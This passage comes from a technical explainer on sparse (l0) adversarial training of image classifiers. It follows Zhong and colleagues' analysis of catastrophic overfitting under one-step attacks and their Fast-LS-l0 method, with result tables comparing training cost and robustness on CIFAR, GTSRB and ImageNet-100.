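| CIFAR-100, 10 pixels | 41.6% (67.0%) | 52.8% (64.3%) | 50.2% (70.9%) | 55.3% (63.8%) |
| GTSRB, 12 pixels | 43.2% (98.4%) | 77.6% (98.4%) | 67.4% (97.8%) | 75.2% (95.6%) |

sAT gained far more than sTRADES. The TRADES loss already contains a kind of soft label, since it compares the prediction on the altered image with the prediction on the original, and this probably accounts for much of sTRADES's original lead. On the traffic signs the improved sAT even overtook sTRADES, though by only 12 of 500 images.

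For sTRADES on CIFAR-10, the changes raised robust accuracy by 3.8 points but lowered clean accuracy by 7.6 points, which is worthwhile only if attacks are common.

Training time remains the main obstacle on larger images. On ImageNet-100, 40 epochs of training on one graphics card took 325 hours with sAT and 359 hours with sTRADES, or about two weeks each.

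## Training with one-step sparse attacks

Most of the training time of sAT and sTRADES goes into the 20 attack iterations for each batch, so running only one would make training much faster. When Zhong and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack with 20 pixels fell from 36.2% to 0.0% for sAT and from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES. They attribute the drop to the pixels that a one-step attack chooses, and they recovered most of the lost accuracy by changing the training loss.

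### How one-step training fails under other norms

One-step training is common under the l-infinity limit. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes one gradient and moves every input value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) describes how such training can collapse, with accuracy against FGSM suddenly rising while accuracy against a stronger attack suddenly falls. In their CIFAR-10 run with a budget of 8/255, this happened around epoch 13 of 200.

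After the collapse, a small step in the FGSM direction fooled their model more often than the full step did. The model had formed a new decision boundary along the attack's path, and the full step skipped the region where the model was wrong. As a remedy, Kim and co-authors look for the smallest fraction of the step that changes the prediction and train on that. Another remedy, GradAlign, penalises the model when its gradient changes direction within the allowed set.

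Training under the l2 limit rarely collapses in this way. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, attribute the difference to gradients that are concentrated in a few input values and that an l-infinity step spreads over the whole image. They measure this concentration by applying the effective support ratio above to the gradient, and use it to choose a norm between l2 and l-infinity during training. They also write that the fundamental mechanism behind the collapse is still unclear. Their method doesn't cover the l0 limit, which is outside that range.

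### The wrong pixels

Zhong and colleagues trained with one-step Sparse-PGD and budgets of 20, 40 and 120 pixels, and all three models overfitted catastrophically. Starting the attack from random noise, which helps under the other norms, did not prevent it. Accuracy on unaltered images swung widely throughout training, even late in the run when the model should have settled, with no sudden switch within a few batches.

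The models also did better on attacked training images than on unaltered ones. This can happen because the attack uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the altered pixels may contain a clue to the answer.

To test whether the step was again too long, Zhong and colleagues multiplied each one-step perturbation by a fraction between 0 and 1, which made the changes smaller but kept the same 20 pixels. The table gives the accuracy of the three models.

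| Pixels in training | 0 (no attack) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 (full attack) | Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 77.5% | 69.1% | 80.4% | 88.0% | 90.2% | 90.4% | 0.0% |
| 40 | 70.2% | 64.3% | 79.8% | 87.4% | 89.6% | 89.6% | 0.0% |
| 120 | 32.5% | 24.5% | 41.5% | 65.2% | 72.8% | 67.6% | 0.0% |

No intermediate fraction fooled these models on most of the images they otherwise classify correctly. One would have if the models had failed the way the l-infinity models do. Zhong and colleagues conclude that scaling finds no successful adversarial examples, which slightly overstates the result, since accuracy dropped by 6 to 8 points at a fraction of 0.2. But Sparse-AutoAttack fooled the models on every image, so there must be damaging perturbations that scaling does not find.

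They could still lie at the same 20 pixels with different colours, because this test shrinks all the changes together and never tries another colour. A comparison of pixel locations makes that unlikely. Zhong and colleagues counted the pixels at which the one-step perturbation differed from the one Sparse-AutoAttack found, then divided by the pixel budget, which gives 2 if the perturbations have no pixel in common. Almost all values lay between 1.75 and 2, so the two attacks almost always shared at most a quarter of their pixels. By chance they would share about 2% with a budget of 20 pixels and 12% with 120. The comparison used models trained with 20-step attacks, so it shows how poorly a one-step attack locates pixels in general but does not describe the collapsed models.

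One step isn't enough for Sparse-PGD because of how it scores pixels. The stored colours are still random at the first update, so a sensitive pixel with the wrong colour loses score, and a one-step attack has no later iterations to correct this.

A larger training budget helps 20-step training, but the one-step model trained with 120 pixels classified less than a third of the unaltered test images correctly.

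Remedies developed for other norms mostly failed too. Zhong and colleagues tuned eight of them for sparse training and tested the models against attacks that could change up to 20 pixels. Five of the eight, including GradAlign, left robust accuracy at 0.0% or 0.1%. Free-AT reached 8.9%, Fast-BAT 14.1% and NuAT 51.9%, compared with 61.7% for 20-step sTRADES. Remedies that adjust the length of a step, or make the gradient more reliable over a short distance, do little to help an attack choose which of 1,024 pixels to change.

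### Why the loss may be rougher under the l0 limit

Zhong and colleagues took the swings in clean accuracy as a sign that a small change in the model's parameters could change the training loss abruptly. They analysed the adversarial loss $\mathcal{L}_k(x,\theta)$, the inner maximum of the adversarial training objective.

They assume that the model itself is smooth. When the parameters $\theta$ change, each class score changes by at most $L_\theta$ times the size of the change. The gradient of each score with respect to the parameters changes by at most $L_{\theta\theta}$ per unit of change in the parameters and $L_{\theta x}$ per unit of change in the image. Constants of this kind are called Lipschitz constants. The first result limits how much the loss can change between two sets of parameters, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$:

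$$|\mathcal{L}_k(x,\theta_1)-\mathcal{L}_k(x,\theta_2)|\le A\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|,\qquad A=2L_\theta\sum_{i\in S_+}y_i.$$

Here $y_i$ is the label's weight on class $i$, and $S_+$ contains the classes whose probability on the attacked image is higher under $\theta_2$ than under $\theta_1$. The adversarial loss is therefore continuous for any perturbation limit.

The second result is about the gradient that training follows, and this gradient can jump:

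$$\|\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_k(x,\theta_1)-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_k(x,\theta_2)\|\le L_{\theta\theta}\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+L_{\theta x}\|\delta_1-\delta_2\|+4L_\theta.$$

Here $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the worst perturbations under the two sets of parameters. The first term on the right vanishes as the parameter change shrinks, but the other two may not.

Suppose one perturbation in the top left of an image gives a loss of 1.00 and another in the bottom right gives 0.99. A tiny update to the model lowers the first loss to 0.98 and doesn't change the second. The adversarial loss falls only from 1.00 to 0.99, but the worst perturbation is now in the opposite corner. The next gradient is therefore computed on a very different image, and following it may undo the last update.

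The maximum size of this jump depends partly on the maximum distance between $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$. The next table gives that distance in three norms for the CIFAR-10 training budgets, calculated from the definitions of the limits.

| Limit and budget | Sum of absolute differences | Euclidean distance | Largest single difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| l0, 360 values | 720 | 26.8 | 1 |
| l1, 24 | 48 | 6.9 | 1 |
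| l2, 0.5 | 55.4 | 1 | 1 |
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 192.8 | 3.5 | 0.06 |

Under the l0 limit, two perturbations can change separate sets of 360 values from one extreme to the other, which gives 720 differences of size 1. Zhong and colleagues give 24 and 1 for the l1 and l2 entries of the first column. These are too small, since two perturbations with an l1 norm of 24 can differ by 48, but the l0 entry is still the largest.

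They claim that the l0 distance is significantly larger in every proper norm. This is true in the first two columns, but in the third l0 ties with l1 and l2. The claim also depends on the enlarged training budget. With 20 pixels (60 values), the sum of differences is at most 120, which is below the l-infinity figure, although the Euclidean distance of 11.0 is still the largest.

### What the measurements add

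These results are upper bounds, so they show that the gradient may jump further under the l0 limit, but not that it does so in a real network. Zhong and colleagues therefore tested this on four CIFAR-10 models, each trained with a one-step method for a different norm.

Zhong and colleagues began with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. Its largest eigenvalues measure the curvature of the loss in the directions where it curves most. Even with a budget of one pixel, the ten largest eigenvalues were higher for the l0 model than for the other three, and they grew with the budget. When the researchers moved the parameters slightly along the two directions where the loss curves most, the l0 loss rose to around 60, while the other losses stayed between about 0.65 and 2.2.

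They also compared the parameter gradients after a one-step attack and after a long attack. The average Euclidean distance between them was 15.8 for the l0 model with one pixel, and between 0.0004 and 0.0009 for the other models.

The distance between worst perturbations cannot explain these gaps. Two single-pixel perturbations differ in at most six channel values, so their Euclidean distance is at most about 2.4, which is less than the distances possible under the l1 and l-infinity limits. Some other property of the l0 model must make its loss so steep.

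The collapse itself could explain the difference between the two gradients, since the l0 model was the only one of the four to overfit catastrophically. A collapsed model has a low loss under the one-step attack and a very high loss under a strong one, so its gradients would differ greatly for that reason alone. The measurements therefore show only that a rough loss and catastrophic overfitting occur together, which Zhong and colleagues call a strong correlation.

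Removing the early stop from 20-step sAT comes closer to a causal test. It led to catastrophic overfitting and raised the length of the parameter gradients into the millions. However, the early stop also changes the perturbations that the model trains on, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of smoothness either.

### Soft labels and the trade-off loss

If a rough loss is the problem, a smoother loss should help, and the two bounds suggest that soft labels could provide one. An ordinary label puts all its weight on the correct class, so the sum in $A$ can reach 1. A soft label spreads its weight, for example 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 over three classes. Class probabilities add up to 1, so they cannot all rise at once. If only the first and third rise, the sum is 0.85, and $A$ falls from $2L_\theta$ to $1.7L_\theta$.

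Soft labels leave the second bound unchanged, as no label appears in it. For that, Zhong and colleagues use a trade-off loss, which mixes the losses on the unaltered and attacked images with a weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

$$(1-w)\,\mathcal{L}(\theta,x)+w\max_{\delta\in S_k(x)}\mathcal{L}(\theta,x+\delta).$$

The terms that allow a jump then become $wL_{\theta x}\|\delta_1-\delta_2\|+2(1+w)L_\theta$. With $w=0.5$, the part that depends on the distance is half as large. The bound is loose, though. Setting $w=0$ is the same as training without an attack, where a smooth model's gradient does not jump, but the bound still allows a jump of $2L_\theta$.

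The TRADES loss combines both ideas, since it includes the loss on the unaltered image and has a kind of soft label built in.

Zhong and colleagues add the same two techniques that they used to improve 20-step training. The running average of predictions comes from self-adaptive training, which is unrelated to sAT despite the similar initials. Each image's soft label $t$ starts as the ordinary one. After a set number of epochs, each new prediction $P(x)$ adjusts it:

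$$t\leftarrow a\,t+(1-a)\,P(x).$$

With $a=0.9$, a label of (1, 0, 0) and a prediction of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) give a new label of (0.96, 0.03, 0.01). Each image also gets a weight $v$ equal to the largest entry of its soft label, so images on which the model has been unsure count less.

The random changes before the attack come from N-FGSM, a one-step method for the l-infinity limit. N-FGSM uses stronger noise than earlier methods and does not clip the result back to the budget. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli had already found that dropping the clipping alone raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43.6% to 47.6%. In the sparse version, the noise changes up to $2k$ random pixels and the attack then changes up to $k$ more. With a training budget of $k = 120$, up to 360 of the 1,024 pixels change, so the noise has a fair chance of hitting locations that the one-step attack misses.

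### How Fast-LS-l0 works

Fast-LS-l0, short for Fast Loss Smoothing, puts these parts together. For each batch of $n$ images, it repeats four steps:

1. Change up to $2k$ random pixels in every image.
2. Run one step of Sparse-PGD on the noisy image $x_i$ to find a perturbation $\delta_i$ that raises the cross-entropy loss against the soft label $t_i$.
3. Update the soft label with the model's prediction on the noisy image.
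4. Adjust the parameters to lower

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i v_i}\sum_i v_i\,\text{CE}\big(P(x_i),t_i\big)+\frac{\mu}{n}\sum_i \text{KL}\big(P(x_i)\,\|\,P(x_i+\delta_i)\big).$$

CE is the cross-entropy, and KL and $\mu$ are the divergence and the weight from the TRADES loss.

The next table shows what each part contributed to robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Sparse-AutoAttack with 20 pixels. All the models were trained with one-step attacks. The last two rows differ in the loss that the attack maximises during training.

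| Training loss | Alone | With noise | With self-adaptive labels | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (sAT) | 0.0% | 0.3% | 29.3% | 43.8% |
| Trade-off loss | 2.6% | 17.5% | 30.3% | 39.2% |
| sTRADES, attack on cross-entropy | 31.0% | 46.9% | 61.4% | 63.0% |
| sTRADES, attack on divergence | 55.4% | 55.9% | 59.4% | 62.6% |

Robust accuracy rises from 0.0% with sAT to 31.0% with the TRADES loss, 61.4% after adding self-adaptive labels and 63.0% after also adding noise, which gives Fast-LS-l0. The version of TRADES that attacks the divergence does much better without the labels and noise, probably because its perturbations are stronger, but its lead disappears with soft labels. It also takes 50% longer than one-step sAT, compared with 25% longer for the version that attacks the cross-entropy.

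The smoothness analysis only partly predicts these results. The simple trade-off loss should have helped because it is the part that lowers the second bound, but by itself it reached only 2.6%, and with both additions it was 4.6 points worse than sAT. The soft comparison inside TRADES evidently has an effect that mixing the two losses lacks.

Label smoothing is another case that the soft-label result does not explain. It gives every wrong class a small fixed share of the label's weight, which satisfies the result's conditions exactly, yet the model's robust accuracy was 0.0%. A lower bound on $A$ is therefore not enough to prevent the collapse. The bound does not separate fixed soft labels, which fail, from labels that follow the model's own predictions, which work.

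Zhong and colleagues also tried smoothing methods from other work. AdvLC, which penalises differences between the model's scores on clean and attacked images, came closest to Fast-LS-l0's 63.0%, reaching 59.6%, while MART reached 48.0%. Adding SWA, which averages the parameters over the course of training, lowered Fast-LS-l0 to 59.1%. They attribute the drop to excessive smoothing and do not claim their combination is the best.

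### Cost and results against 20-step training

On CIFAR-10, Zhong and colleagues trained Fast-LS-l0 in 50 minutes on one graphics card. The best 20-step model, sTRADES with the same soft labels and noise, took 5 hours and 22 minutes to train and was 2.5 points more robust. The table compares the two with plain 20-step sTRADES.

| Data and test budget | Training | Time | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
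| CIFAR-10, 20 pixels | Fast-LS-l0 | 50 min | 82.5% | 63.0% |
| | sTRADES | 5.5 h | 89.8% | 61.7% |
| | sTRADES, improved | 5 h 22 min | 82.2% | 65.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 pixels | Fast-LS-l0 | 1 h 5 min | 65.3% | 52.2% |
| | sTRADES | 5 h 10 min | 70.9% | 50.2% |
| | sTRADES, improved | 5 h 40 min | 63.8% | 55.3% |
| GTSRB, 12 pixels | Fast-LS-l0 | 7 min | 97.8% | 63.2% |
| | sTRADES | 1 h 6 min | 97.8% | 67.4% |
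| | sTRADES, improved | 1 h 7 min | 95.6% | 75.2% |
| ImageNet-100, 200 pixels | Fast-LS-l0 | 44 h | 82.4% | 72.4% |
| | sTRADES | 359 h | 84.8% | 75.8% |
| | sTRADES, improved | 360 h | 82.4% | 77.8% |

One-step training was five to ten times as fast as training with 20 attack steps. The speedup was less than twentyfold because, with the TRADES loss, each batch also needs a forward and backward pass on the clean images and another on the attacked ones. In total, each batch takes about 22 such passes with 20 attack steps and three with one.

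The time saved matters most on ImageNet-100, where training drops from 15 days to less than two. Fast-LS-l0 was 5.4 points less robust there than the improved 20-step model, a difference of 27 of the 500 test images. The gap was 3.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 12.0 on the traffic signs. Attacking the divergence raised the one-step result on the traffic signs to 67.8% and took two more minutes, but made almost no difference on CIFAR-100.

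On both CIFAR datasets, Fast-LS-l0 was slightly more robust than plain 20-step sTRADES, but its clean accuracy was 7.3 and 5.6 points lower. The improved 20-step models lost at least as much clean accuracy, so the loss comes from the soft labels and noise, not the shorter attack.

Smoothing also made the gradients less misleading. On the plain 20-step sTRADES model for CIFAR-10, Sparse-RS beat the better version of Sparse-PGD by about 20 points. On the Fast-LS-l0 model the gap was under 2 points: the model still classified 65.4% of the images correctly under Sparse-RS and 67.2% under Sparse-PGD.

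The attacks then break different images, which makes the ensemble more useful. On the traffic signs, Sparse-RS left 75.2% of the images correctly classified by the model trained with Fast-LS-l0, and each version of Sparse-PGD left 74.4%, but the three together left only 63.2%. Since each attack misses many images that another breaks, a fourth would probably break more. On the ImageNet-100 model, σ-zero, adapted to count pixels, left 74.0%. No single attack in Sparse-AutoAttack left so few, so adding σ-zero might well lower the ensemble's 72.4%.
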